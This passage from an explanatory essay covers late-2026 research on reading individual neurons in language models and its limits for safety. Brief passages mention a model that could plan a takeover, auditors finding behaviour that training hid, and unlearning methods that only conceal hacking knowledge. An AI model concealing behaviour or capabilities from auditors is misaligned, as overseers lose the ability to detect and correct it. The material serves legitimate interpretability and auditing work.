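Supporters of formal methods also predicted that AI would soon make proofs take much less work, and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show that it has. The work of writing proofs is now a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. But those proofs are about software, where people can state the rules exactly. Dickson's objection is about cells, weather and people, and a faster verifier doesn't supply the missing rules for those. In late 2026, the proposal is therefore much more convincing for software than for an AI that acts in the wider world.

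### Readable neurons

Most people in this dispute assumed that trained networks could not be read in detail, but research in 2026 has cast doubt on that. Each neuron in a language model calculates one number from its inputs. The network multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number and adds the result to a running record, which later neurons take as input. Researchers had largely given up on explaining single neurons, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, and studied that instead.

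In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that using autoencoders might be unnecessary. The model's neurons divided up its work as sparsely as autoencoders did, with only a few units mattering at a time.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, whose most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which both have. He also describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

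Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He couldn't yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures come from different models and different methods.

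Two other papers report similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. A description of what activates the neuron missed this, but what it adds is easy to state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

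IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata was too generous about what counts as a single meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that even if every description were correct, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with one for socks, and could even form part of a plan to take over the world.

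Trained networks now seem to be like ordinary programs in this respect, since someone may be able to say correctly what most of the neurons do and still not know what the model will do. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, but its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a fact can involve many more than two neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. These neurons were generally related to the fact, so people could make sense of them, but no single neuron contained it.

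The running record makes this harder because every neuron adds to it and any later neuron may read it, much as the modules in Parnas's flowchart design depended on one another through shared tables. No interface limits which neurons can affect which. But Shone and Dunlap also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network's layers. The record's format is therefore fairly stable, which should make it easier to trace how neurons work together.

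Cammarata is optimistic that people can close the gap. He argues that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He suggests this might be most of what people need, but calls that idea highly speculative. Nanda's worry, however, is about what would remain unknown even with a correct description of every neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's work but recalled that researchers took up this kind of study partly to anticipate harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on familiar text doesn't yet let them anticipate such behaviour.

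Reading neurons is already useful for finding problems. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after a model's further training, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden in the model. Like testing, reading neurons can't show that an auditor has found everything. Neurons were also usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But by reading neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tried for making a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss.
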